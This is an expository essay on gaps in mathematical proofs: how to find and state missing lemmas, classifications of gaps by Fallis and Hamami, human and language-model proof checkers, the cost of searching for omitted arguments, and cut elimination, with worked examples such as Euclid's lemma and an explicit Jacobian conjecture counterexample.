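# Checking mathematical steps that leave out part of the argument

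## What proofs leave out and who has to supply it

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from statements already accepted to a new one, the theorem. Mathematicians almost never write one out in full. They skip inferences they expect the reader to supply, and often mark the place with "clearly" or "it is easy to see". The short proof below leaves out one such inference. It is meant to show that no finite list contains all the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 (3, 7, 11, 19 and so on).

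> Take any finite list p₁, …, pₙ of such primes, and let N = 4p₁p₂⋯pₙ − 1. Clearly N has a prime factor q that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. This q is not on the list, because every prime on the list divides N + 1, and no prime divides both N and N + 1. So the list is incomplete.

The whole proof depends on the sentence with "clearly", but no reason is given for it, so a reader who wants one has to work it out. N is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. A product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, since (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1. But N leaves remainder 3, so its prime factors cannot all leave remainder 1. A reader who does not work through an argument like this is taking the author's word for it.

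### Steps, lemmas and gaps

A *step* is one assertion in a proof, offered as following from what came before. A *lemma* is a smaller statement that an author proves separately to use in a larger proof. The fact about products of numbers with remainder 1 is an *unstated lemma*, because it could serve as a lemma but the proof above neither states nor proves it. A *gap* is a place where a step does not follow from the written text without further argument. *Filling* the gap means writing out an argument that leads from the available facts to the step's assertion, though such an argument may not exist.

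A logically valid argument can also have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* gives the example "2 + 2 = 4, hence there are infinitely many primes". Logicians count this as valid because the conclusion cannot be false, but it doesn't show the reader why there are infinitely many primes.

Formal proofs have an exact standard for what counts as a gap. Harrison, in *Formal Proof*, defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language with a fixed set of permitted moves, so that a machine can verify it. Programs that do this, such as Lean, are called proof assistants. Any line that no permitted move produces from earlier lines is a gap, so a formal proof must spell out even steps that people take without noticing. Suppose a and b are whole numbers and a + √b = 2 + √22. Anyone can see that a is 2 and b is 22. *Translating Informal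 Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) uses this as an example of a leap that a formal prover must justify, by contradiction. One way is to write √b = (2 − a) + √22 and square both sides. If a were not 2, √22 would have to be a ratio of whole numbers, and it is not.

Ordinary written proofs have no formal rulebook. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) describes a proof in practice as a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. It also gives the usual defence of this loose standard, which is that a reader may question any step and the author can, in principle, keep expanding it until it reaches the axioms.

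In *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, Hamami tries three ways of defining a gap in terms of formal derivations, and none works well. If every inference without a written formal derivation is a gap, then most published proofs are full of inferences that count as gaps but that no mathematician would consider gaps. If only an inference that *cannot* have a formal derivation is a gap, then an author could go from the axioms to the prime number theorem (a deep result on how primes become less frequent) in a single step without leaving a gap. The third option is to call an inference a gap when turning it into a formal derivation is not routine. But nobody has said precisely what "routine" means, and experience with proof assistants suggests that the translation is almost never routine.

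Mathematicians differ on which inferences need no further argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a paper on a project to formalize Euclid's *Elements*, marks 17 gaps in Book III but acknowledges that what counts as a gap is subjective. One gap that is hard to dispute is in Proposition 35, which concerns two lines that cross inside a circle. Euclid proves it when both lines pass through the centre and when neither does, but he omits the case where only one does, so the project had to add it.

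### Why authors leave things out

The most obvious reason proofs leave out steps is length. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) broke down textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis, the theory behind calculus, into 26,116 separate statements for a proof assistant to verify. Even exercises therefore needed between eight and nine statements each on average. Many inferences in such solutions depend on conditions that authors easily leave implicit, such as a denominator being nonzero, a quantity being positive or a series converging.

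Writing down every step would make a proof longer and harder to read. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, describes published proofs as messages from one mathematician to others, and full detail would make the message too long to take in. On this view, omissions are an accepted part of communicating the idea, though an omitted part may contain a serious error.

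How much an author can omit depends on the reader. According to *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network* (2018), mathematical writing customarily relies on readers to resolve ambiguities, identify unstated assumptions and fill in the gaps. The actual reader may not be the one the author had in mind. Greiffenhagen repeats a remark by the mathematician Ralph Boas about how three colleagues used the word "obvious": Bohnenblust meant that something was obvious, Bochner that it would take half an hour's work, and von Neumann that it would take a genius three months.

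Conventions of a specialty cause the same trouble. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a language model check a proof about a certain kind of group. Specialists take it for granted that such groups are linear, which roughly means that one can write their elements as matrices, and the proof left this out. The model lacked the convention. Its output correctly stated that the general definition does not imply linearity, and it did not pass the step.

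### Three situations behind one "clearly"

Suppose the author of the opening proof did the multiplication on scrap paper and left it out because it seemed too dull to print. The missing argument exists, and the author has it. If the author had instead remembered seeing something similar, felt sure, and never worked it out, the printed sentence would be the same and would still be true.

Then let a third author try the same trick on primes that leave remainder 1, such as 5, 13 and 17. This author sets N = 4p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 1 and writes: "Clearly N has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4." If the list contains only the prime 5, then N is 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. No argument can fill this gap, because the assertion is false. (The theorem itself is true, and a different choice of N proves it. An unfillable gap ruins the proof without necessarily ruining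 the result.)

These situations look alike on the page. They resemble a classification that the philosopher Don Fallis published in 2003. Publication does not guarantee that anyone has worked out the missing argument. Fallis argued that gaps no mathematician has ever bridged are not unusual, and that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs containing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later research by Andersen in support.

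A reader can settle the matter by filling the gap or by finding a counterexample such as 21. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the missing argument may not exist or may be beyond this reader. Sun built that distinction into the model's instructions, which count a step as flawed only if the model can identify a definite fault, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. A step that the model merely cannot complete stays open. But if the model stops making progress, the procedure ends by rejecting the whole proof.

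### Who does the checking

A *checker* is anyone or anything that judges a proof. The oldest kind in organized use is the *referee*, a mathematician whom a journal asks to judge a submitted paper. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, most of them journal editors, who described checking as slow, hard work. This is one reason journals often rely on a single report. Unlike many other checkers, referees can send a question back to the author when they cannot follow a step.

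*Labelers* are people paid to mark a model's reasoning as correct or incorrect, step by step or as a whole. Their marks are used in *process supervision*, which trains a model on judgements of its individual reasoning steps, not only its final answer. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels and trained a reward model, a model that scores another model's output, to predict them. From many attempted solutions to each problem, this reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers.

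The reward model learns to give high scores to whatever the labelers approve. If they accept unexplained steps, training a model to earn high scores won't teach it to explain them.

Human labels are expensive, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for reward models of this kind. One substitute, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right final answer. This is a doubtful replacement for human labels when checking for gaps, because a true assertion can lead to right answers just as often without an argument as with one.

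The newest checker is the *model judge*, a language model asked to decide whether a proof or a step is correct. Human checking is slow and costly, and Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe model judges as a response to growing demand for checking. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release, that human attention cannot keep up.

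Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. The same post classifies 656 preprints from before August 2026 by whether a counterexample to something in them had turned up. About 28% had a literal gap where the intent was clear, 30% had an error with a simple repair, and 6% had a central claim that needed reworking. Among 137 preprints from August and September, two (1.5%) had a central claim that needed reworking. The drop is consistent with AI review catching these errors before posting, but two papers is a small count.

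A model judge needs instructions on which gaps to tolerate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore routine algebra that a competent reader can supply mechanically. The judge should flag a gap if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. The judge therefore has to estimate what another reader could do, which is a different task from finding the argument itself.

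### Two ways to be wrong

A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a flawed step or proof, and a *false rejection* when it fails a sound one. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here because papers use them in opposite ways. Lightman and colleagues call a solution a false positive when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning and gets credit for it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, count "contains an error" as the positive result, so they treat passing a flawed proof as a false *negative*. Naik and colleagues also call this a false negative.

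When a proof has gaps, a checker risks either rejecting a correct proof or accepting a wrong one. A checker who fails every proof with a gap will fail this section's opening proof, about remainder 3, and nearly every proof in the journals, while one who accepts every "clearly" will also pass the broken version about remainder 1. It is easy to reduce one error by increasing the other. Barkallah and colleagues, for example, run a model judge several times on the same proof and accept the proof only if every run does. Additional runs can only add objections, so false acceptances fall and false rejections rise. Reducing both errors at once requires a checker who can tell which gaps can be filled.

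### Is checking still the easier job?

People usually think checking a proof is easier than finding one, since the checker only has to evaluate a candidate. The philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that a mathematician finds a proof by insight and good fortune, and that others can then check it. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, objected that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof can take as much insight and luck as finding a proof, and that some mistakes have gone unnoticed for decades or even centuries.

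For formal proofs, Quine is plainly right. Barkallah and colleagues give two reasons: every step has a single precise meaning, and the proof divides into units that a checker can verify one at a time. But at a gap in an ordinary proof, the checker has no argument to evaluate and must look for one, as the author did or should have done. This search takes a minute in the opening proof, but in the one-step "proof" of the prime number theorem that Hamami considers, it would amount to proving the theorem. Published proofs and the reasoning of language models fall somewhere between these two cases, and the question is how much of the checker's advantage remains when part of the proof is missing.

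## Finding what a step leaves out

Before a checker can fill a gap, someone has to work out what is missing, which the text rarely states. Every step in a proof is a claim that some assertion a follows from the facts available at that point, written Γ ⊢ a. The symbol Γ stands for those facts: the theorem's hypotheses, the definitions, the earlier steps and any known results the author may use. Logicians usually reserve ⊢ for formal derivations, but here it covers ordinary arguments too.

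The search goes in this order:

1. Write out the assertion a in full, spelling out every "it" and "this".
2. List the facts in Γ that bear on a.
3. Ask what else a needs.
4. State the missing lemma, L, exactly, including what kind of objects it is about.
5. Try to break L on special cases.
6. If L survives, try to prove it.

L fills the gap only if Γ and L together imply a, and Γ alone implies L. The second condition is easy to forget. Trying to refute L comes before trying to prove it because a counterexample, if one exists, often takes only a minute to find. Sun's method, in which a language model expands a proof step by step, automates part of this search.

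### A missing lemma worked in full

The following is the usual proof that the square root of a prime number is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of whole numbers.

> Let p be prime, and suppose √p = n/m, where n and m are positive whole numbers with no common factor above 1. Then n² = pm², so p divides n², so p divides n. Write n = pk. Then m² = pk², so p divides m as well. This contradicts the choice of n and m.

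The step asserts that p divides n, given that p is prime, n is a whole number and p divides n². To see what else the step needs besides p dividing n², a checker can run the proof on a number for which the theorem is false. The square root of 4 is 2/1, so some step must fail when 4 replaces p. This step fails because, with n = 2 and m = 1, the number 4 divides n² but not n. Any argument for the step must therefore use the fact that p is prime, which the printed proof assumes at the start but never visibly uses.

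The missing lemma can be stated in more than one way. "If d divides n², then d divides n" is too strong, as the example of 4 showed. "If a prime p divides n², then p divides n" is true and sufficient, but it only repeats the step. Following Jeremy Avigad, Hamami points out in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* that a reader who cannot see why a conclusion follows from its premises faces the same task as someone asked to prove "if these premises, then this conclusion". That conditional is always sufficient to complete the argument, but writing it down seldom helps the reader prove it.

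A more useful choice is Euclid's lemma: if a prime p divides a product ab, then p divides a or p divides b. Taking a = b = n gives the step. The lemma is a little stronger than the proof needs. It fails if p is replaced by 6, because 6 divides 2 × 3 but neither factor, yet 6 still divides n whenever it divides n². A counterexample to the checker's lemma may therefore refute only the checker's guess, and the author's step may still be correct.

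Philosophers who study everyday arguments face a similar choice. In *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, Hitchcock describes the common view that an argument whose conclusion does not follow has an unexpressed "gap-filling" premise that would make it follow. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a different work, warns against treating every unstated assumption as such a premise. For example, the proof above assumes that p has a square root, but adding this to Γ would not help anyone get from n² to n.

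Next, the reader can test special cases. If p is 2, the step holds because the square of an odd number is odd. If p is 3, it holds because a number that is not a multiple of 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2, and its square leaves remainder 1 either way. A similar check works for 5 or any other single prime. The lemma passes these checks, but there are infinitely many primes, so it needs a general argument.

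One way to show that p is a factor of n whenever it is a factor of n² is to note that n² has the same prime factors as n, each occurring twice as often. This argument relies on unique factorization, the theorem that a whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. Whether Γ contains that theorem depends on where the proof appears. Buzzard (2012), in *An inductive proof of fundamental theorem of arithmetic*, describes the standard undergraduate route, which uses Euclid's lemma in proving unique factorization. In a course that takes this route, filling the gap by unique factorization would be circular.

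The lemma has a short proof. Suppose p divides ab but does not divide a. Let d be the smallest positive number of the form λp + μa, where λ and μ are whole numbers, positive, negative or zero. Dividing p by d leaves a remainder equal to p minus a multiple of d, so the remainder also has the form λp + μa. It is smaller than d, so it must be 0, and d divides p. The same reasoning shows that d divides a. The only positive divisors of p are 1 and p, and p does not divide a, so d = 1. Hence λp + μa = 1 for some λ and μ. Multiplying by b gives λpb + μab = b. Since p divides both terms on the left, it divides b.

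### The same words about different numbers

Now consider the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers and √−5 is a square root of −5. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two of them gives another. Call a² + 5b² the size of such a number; the size of a product is then the product of the sizes. The number 2 has size 4. If 2 were a product of two numbers other than 1 and −1, each would have size 2, but a² + 5b² never equals 2. So 2 does not split any further, and it looks like a prime. Yet

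(1 + √−5)² = 1 + 2√−5 − 5 = 2(−2 + √−5),

so 2 divides the square of 1 + √−5. It does not divide 1 + √−5 itself, since half of that number is ½ + ½√−5, whose coefficients are not whole.

The proof of Euclid's lemma fails at the division step for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. With ordinary whole numbers, one can always make the remainder smaller than the divisor. But when dividing 1 + √−5 by 2, subtracting any multiple of 2 leaves both coefficients odd, so the remainder's size, a² + 5b², is at least 1 + 5 = 6, while the size of 2 is 4.

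The inference also fails in an even simpler system, the numbers 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, which leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The product of any two of these numbers is also in the system. The number 9 cannot be factored into smaller numbers in the system, because 3 is not in it. Yet 9 divides 21² = 441 = 9 × 49 and does not divide 21.

An omitted lemma can therefore be true in one setting and false in another, even though the proof reads the same in both. Larvor (2011) holds in *How to think about informal proofs* that this is typical of informal arguments, whose validity depends on their content as well as their logical form. Some inferences work on any subject, such as the one from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Others work only on subjects with certain features. The proof of Euclid's lemma above, for example, needs division with a small remainder, and someone who accepts the step as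 "a standard fact about primes" hasn't checked that such division is possible. Gabriel Lamé's 1847 attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem relied on unique factorization in number systems that do not all have it.

Unique factorization is easy to take for granted. Cook (2020), in *Fundamental Theorem of Arithmetic*, recalls being unimpressed by the theorem at first, and says it seems trivial until one sees similar settings where it is false. Lancaster University's *Proof of the Fundamental Theorem of Arithmetic* gives students the same reason for proving it. The University of Cambridge's *Why the fundamental theorem of arithmetic isn't trivial* suggests that the theorem seems obvious because schools teach a factorizing procedure that obviously works. But a procedure that always produces one factorization does not show that no other exists. According to *The fundamental theorem of arithmetic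 dissected* (1997), it is only a slight exaggeration to say that the theorem went from unknown to obvious without any mathematician thinking of a proof.

### What the author knew

Finding the missing lemma does not show how it came to be missing. *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (Fallis, 2003) classifies gaps by what the author had in mind and what they had checked.

An author leaves an *inferential* gap when the sequence of statements the author has in mind is not a proof. Seoane (2025), in *Lagunas expresivas en la demostración euclidiana*, recounts Fallis's example of a 1968 paper in which Richard Kershner claimed to have listed every type of convex pentagon that can tile a plane. The list was incomplete, so no argument could have proved the claim.

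A gap is *enthymematic* when the author has a sequence of statements in mind but does not write all of it down. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise.) Kurt Gödel published only a sketch of the proof of his second incompleteness theorem, which says roughly that a consistent formal theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Later mathematicians confirmed that he had a proof. Kershner's paper had both kinds of gap, since it also left out much of the argument Kershner had in mind.

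An author leaves an *untraversed* gap when they don't try to verify directly that each statement follows from the earlier ones. The best-known example is in the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians accept the theorem although its proof depends on a computer search that no person has followed case by case. Fallis calls a gap *universally* untraversed if the author also has no reason to think anyone else has gone through the missing part. According to Fallis, authors leave such gaps when they are sure the details would work out and see nothing to gain from doing them.

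The step from "p divides n²" to "p divides n" could be any of these gaps. It is an enthymematic gap if a textbook author knows Euclid's lemma and omits it, and an untraversed gap if the author has never checked the step. It is an inferential gap if the author relies on the same step for the numbers a + b√−5, where it can fail.

Seoane mainly objects that Fallis treats a proof's reasoning and its writing as independent, and so misses how the written part guides a reader through the part left out. Seoane also doubts that an inferential gap differs from a plain error. In practice, a checker cannot tell from the page which kind of gap the author left.

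A thought experiment by Hamami suggests a partial remedy. One mathematician claims to have verified a proof, and another challenges the claim by asking how the first knows a premise or why a conclusion follows. The first may answer only from knowledge acquired before making the claim, without new reasoning. An author can therefore answer at once if the gap is enthymematic, but not if it is untraversed. A referee's question to an author resembles such a challenge, but the referee cannot tell whether the author already had the answer or worked it out after being asked.

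### Gaps relative to a community

Hamami's own definition of a gap starts from what a reader does when making an inference. The logician Dag Prawitz proposed that an inference is an operation on *grounds*, meaning justifications. In a proof by induction, for example, one has a ground for the claim about 0 and a way to turn a ground for the claim about any number into a ground for the claim about the next. The operation applies this step n times to produce a ground for the claim about n. An inference is valid if its operation produces a ground for its conclusion.

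Hamami adds that what counts as a ground depends on a community's standards. A gap is then a failure to draw a valid inference by those standards, and each of Fallis's categories is a different kind of failure. In an inferential gap, the author wrongly judges the result to be a ground. In an enthymematic gap, the author fails to communicate the operations, and in an untraversed gap, the author fails to carry them out.

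The definition also covers a kind of gap that Fallis does not list, the *rigorization* gap, which appears when standards change. The proof of Euclid's first proposition relies on the diagram to show that two circles cross. Readers accepted such inferences for about two thousand years, but modern geometers require an argument, so a proof that was complete by the older standards now has a gap. Definitions based on formal derivation cannot describe this change because they apply one fixed standard to every period.

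The main objection, which Hamami acknowledges, is to the account's requirement that anyone who understands a mathematical statement can recognize what would count as a ground for it. A schoolchild can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, but very few people could recognize a correct proof of it. Prawitz answers by defining a statement's meaning as what counts as a ground for it, but critics have found problems with that too. Until someone specifies the grounds, a checker using the definition must decide case by case whether a particular "clearly" meets the community's standard.

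### Proofs that could become formal

According to Hamami, the standard view among mathematicians is that a proof is rigorous if one could routinely translate it into a formal proof. This view goes back to Saunders Mac Lane and to Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of French mathematicians. In an earlier paper, Hamami had found "routinely" too vague to define a gap. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* defines a translation as routine if an algorithm could carry it out, however long and tedious the work.

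The algorithm follows what the reader of a proof supposedly does. If an inference is not immediate, the reader looks for intermediate steps, using methods that are common knowledge in the field and take a reasonable time. Each remaining inference is an instance of a rule the reader learned in training. For example, a student who has proved that n is even whenever n² is even can then use "X² is even, so X is even" as a single rule. Since the student derived this rule from earlier ones, the algorithm can replace each use of it with its derivation, and repeat the process until only axioms and basic logic remain.

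This explains why experienced readers often see no gap where a beginner does. It also suggests how they go wrong. A reader who has used the rule "if a prime divides X², it divides X" for years with ordinary whole numbers may apply it without noticing to numbers of the form a + b√−5, where it can fail.

The logician John Alan Robinson objected that formalizing a proof usually takes ingenuity and feels like a new problem. Hamami replies that an algorithmic procedure need not be easy. Fenner Tanswell objected that one informal proof can correspond to several formal ones, so the view has to explain which of them makes the informal proof rigorous. Hamami answers that the relevant ones are those the routine translation produces.

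Hamami leaves open an empirical objection. The argument for the view depends on a description of how mathematicians judge proofs, which has to be tested by observation. If experts sometimes accept a step because the author is reliable, or because the result agrees with examples they know, their approval does not guarantee that a translation exists. The view also gives limited help with a particular gap, because the first stage of the translation is to fill it. Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, argues for using several models of rigor, each accounting for different features of it. One is formalizability, and others treat proofs as dialogues or recipes for action.

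### Phrases that mark a gap, and gaps without one

Some phrases tell the reader that the author has left something out. They differ in how much they reveal about the missing argument.

| Phrase | What the reader has to supply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Similarly", "in the same way" | An earlier argument, adapted to a new case | The earlier argument used something the new case lacks |
| "Without loss of generality" | A reason why the other cases reduce to this one | The cases are not interchangeable |
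| "By the standard argument" | A known proof from elsewhere | Its conditions do not hold here |
| "Clearly", "it is easy to see" | Any argument that works | There may be none, and the phrase gives no hint |

"Similarly" is often harmless. Seoane discusses Euclid's proof that when two lines cross, the opposite angles are equal. Euclid proves this in detail for one pair of angles and says the proof for the other pair is similar, and changing the letters does give the second proof.

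In another of Seoane's examples, changing the letters does not fill in every omitted case. To find the centre of a circle, Euclid draws a chord AB with midpoint D, then the line through D at right angles to AB. He claims that the centre is F, the midpoint of the part of that line inside the circle. Suppose the centre is some other point G. Then G is equally far from A and B, so the line DG is also at right angles to AB. Two different lines through D cannot both be at right angles to AB, so G is not the centre. Euclid adds that the same method rules out every point except F. The example interests Seoane because there are infinitely many such points, so nobody could write out the omitted cases one by one. But if G lies on the line through D and F, then DG and DF are the same line and there is no contradiction. That case needs a different argument. A centre on this line would be equally far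 from the two points where the line meets the circle, so it would be their midpoint, F.

"Without loss of generality" usually depends on a symmetry. An author proving something about the sum a + b + c may assume that a ≥ b ≥ c, because reordering the numbers leaves the sum unchanged. The same assumption is a mistake for a²b + b²c + c²a, which equals 25 when a, b, c are 3, 2, 1 but 23 when they are 1, 2, 3. For this expression, the author may assume only that a is the largest.

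"By the standard argument" can be wrong even when the assertion is true. No ratio of two numbers of the form a + b√−5 has a square equal to 2, but the standard proof fails for these numbers, as shown above. A different proof works by writing the ratio as r + s√−5, with r and s rational. Its square is r² − 5s² + 2rs√−5, which can equal 2 only if r or s is 0. If r = 0, then −5s² = 2, which is impossible. If s = 0, then r² = 2, which is also impossible because √2 is irrational.

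Gaps that no phrase marks are harder to find, because any inference in the proof could contain one. Some are harmless. To prove that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides, Euclid supposes that one of those sides is longer and derives a contradiction. He omits the case where the other side is longer. Seoane remarks that no reader takes this for a mistake, since the missing case repeats the first with the letters exchanged.

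An author who writes "clearly" has at least noticed that something is missing. When the author has not noticed, no such phrase marks the gap, and a reader with the same training may miss it too. In the proof about √p, the only word at the gap is "so". Written proofs also sometimes leave premises implicit, as Hamami points out, so the reader has to recover them before checking whether the step follows.

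A checker can look for such gaps by writing a reason beside every step and stopping wherever no reason comes to mind. This is slow, and a checker who is used to accepting a rule can give a bad reason as quickly as a good one. Another method is to run the proof on a case where the theorem is false, such as 4 in place of p, since at least one step must fail there too. This method does not depend on the wording or on what seems obvious to the reader, but it needs a case close enough to the theorem for most of the proof to carry over, and a checker may not know of one.

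## Estimating the work of filling a gap

A checker who has stated the missing lemma still has to prove it. The work this takes depends mainly on how long the omitted argument is and how many wrong approaches the checker could try while looking for it.

### Checking a derivation and finding one

If every line of a formal derivation names its rule and the earlier lines it uses, a machine can check the derivation in one pass. The time this takes is roughly proportional to the derivation's length.

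Finding a derivation is a search. Suppose a machine has to decide whether a given formula has a derivation of at most n symbols. Counting symbols is more exact than counting lines, because a single line can be very long. The machine could try every string of up to n symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n.

Deciding whether a short derivation exists is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, which deals only with words like "and", "or" and "not". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, here the derivation, that a machine can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into this one. A fast method for finding short derivations would therefore also solve many scheduling and packing problems quickly,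 and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The result requires writing n in unary, as a row of n strokes. In decimal notation, seven digits are enough to request a derivation of a million symbols, so just writing out the answer could take exponentially longer than reading the question. In unary, the question is at least as long as the derivation, so any difficulty must come from the search.

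Kurt Gödel raised nearly the same question in a letter to John von Neumann on 20 March 1956, translated in Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006). Let φ(n) be the number of steps that the best possible machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. Gödel stated that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and asked how much faster it grows. If it grew only like n or n², a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, because one could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless. The letter came to light in the late 1980s. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (2010) that its question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also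 quick to solve.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest formulas of each length. Authors omit steps they expect readers to find easy, so the result does not show that a typical gap marked "clearly" is hard to fill. It does show that we have no reason to expect gaps to be quick to fill just because finished derivations are quick to check.

### A counterexample with nothing left out

Checking and finding came apart dramatically in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each point to another point by polynomial formulas. Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, which one calculates from its partial derivatives. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is a constant other than zero, a second polynomial map reverses the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample and announced it in a casual post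 on X, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For the second point, xy = −3/2 and 1 + xy = −1/2. The first coordinate of the image is therefore −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

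In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called verifying the counterexample extremely quick but thought brute force highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample is a map given by three polynomials of degree up to seven in three variables. Its determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero, while each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement, and Lean verifications appeared the same day.

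Expanding the determinant by hand is tedious, but the checker has nothing to search for, because anyone who follows the fixed procedure will finish. Tao's explanation of where the map comes from is much more informative, but it has gaps. At one point ad + bc = 1 and, ignoring multiples of a², cb² = 1 + abd. Tao substitutes the first equation into the second and obtains 2cb² = 1 + b "after some algebra". The missing line is abd = b(1 − bc) = b − cb². Because Tao names the equation to substitute, the reader has almost no searching to do.

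### Counting the possibilities

Suppose that a reader can try 10 inferences at each point of an argument, and that the author has skipped 6 in a row. A reader who searches blindly has 10⁶ possible sequences to try. If the author adds one sentence stating what holds after the third inference, the reader has two separate searches of 10³ sequences each, or 2 × 10³ in total, which is 500 times fewer.

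| What the author states between the premises and the conclusion | Sequences to try |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁶ = 1,000,000 |
| The result of the third inference | 2 × 10³ = 2,000 |
| The results of the second and fourth | 3 × 10² = 300 |
| The result of every inference | 6 × 10 = 60 |

Experts do far better than blind search, partly because they don't treat the 10 options alike. If the right inference is always one of the two that look most promising, only 2⁶ = 64 sequences remain. Tests such as replacing p with 4 in the proof about √p also rule out many approaches before the search begins.

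Experts also take larger steps. A reader who knows a theorem that replaces three inferences has only two steps to find. Even with 100 theorems to choose from at each step, there are 100² = 10,000 possible sequences.

A reader can also work from both ends. Three inferences forward from the known facts lead to at most 10³ statements. If there are also 10 ways to work backward from any statement, three inferences backward from the conclusion lead to at most another 10³. Any statement on both lists completes the argument. This reader examines 2 × 10³ possibilities, as many as if the author had stated the midpoint, but also has to store both lists and compare them.

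The calculation shows why the work can grow much faster than the number of omitted lines, and why one intermediate statement can help so much. It does not predict how long a real gap will take to fill, because nobody can count the options at each point of an ordinary proof, and the right one may not be on any standard list. The proof of Euclid's lemma above begins with the smallest positive number of the form λp + μa, and a reader could easily try every routine move without thinking of it. If the step is false, a complete search shows only that no argument of six such inferences exists, and does not rule out a longer one. The model also does not settle whether a reader needs the author's competence to fill a gap.

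### What a stated lemma saves

Stating a midpoint makes a proof easier to find. A lemma can also make the proof itself much shorter if the proof uses it more than once. Suppose that P(0) is true and that, for every whole number x, P(x) implies P(x + 1). The direct way to reach P(1,024) applies this implication 1,024 times. A faster way applies it twice to prove a lemma, that P(x) implies P(x + 2) for every x. Applying the lemma twice proves that P(x) implies P(x + 4), and so on. The tenth lemma takes P(x) to P(x + 1,024), and one use of it gives P(1,024). That makes 21 applications instead of 1,024. (Mathematical induction would be quicker still, but it is an additional principle.)

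In the sequent calculus, a formal system that Gerhard Gentzen published in 1935, the rule for using a lemma is called *cut*. If A follows from Γ, and C follows from Γ together with A, then C follows from Γ. Gentzen proved that one can convert any derivation in the system into one without cut.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a version of the argument. Suppose the lemma is "if B then D". A derivation proves the lemma by assuming B and deriving D, and uses it by proving B and continuing from D. One can instead prove B, derive D from it, and then continue. This replaces the cut on "if B then D" with cuts on the shorter formulas B and D. Repeating the process eventually removes every cut.

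Every formula in a derivation without cuts is part of a formula in the theorem, apart from the particular terms that replace variables, so someone searching for such a derivation never has to invent a lemma. However, removing a lemma that is used in several places makes a derivation longer, because the lemma's proof must be repeated in each place. In the example about P, this brings back all 1,024 applications. According to *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, for some theorems of propositional logic, even the shortest cut-free proof is exponentially longer than the shortest proof with cuts.

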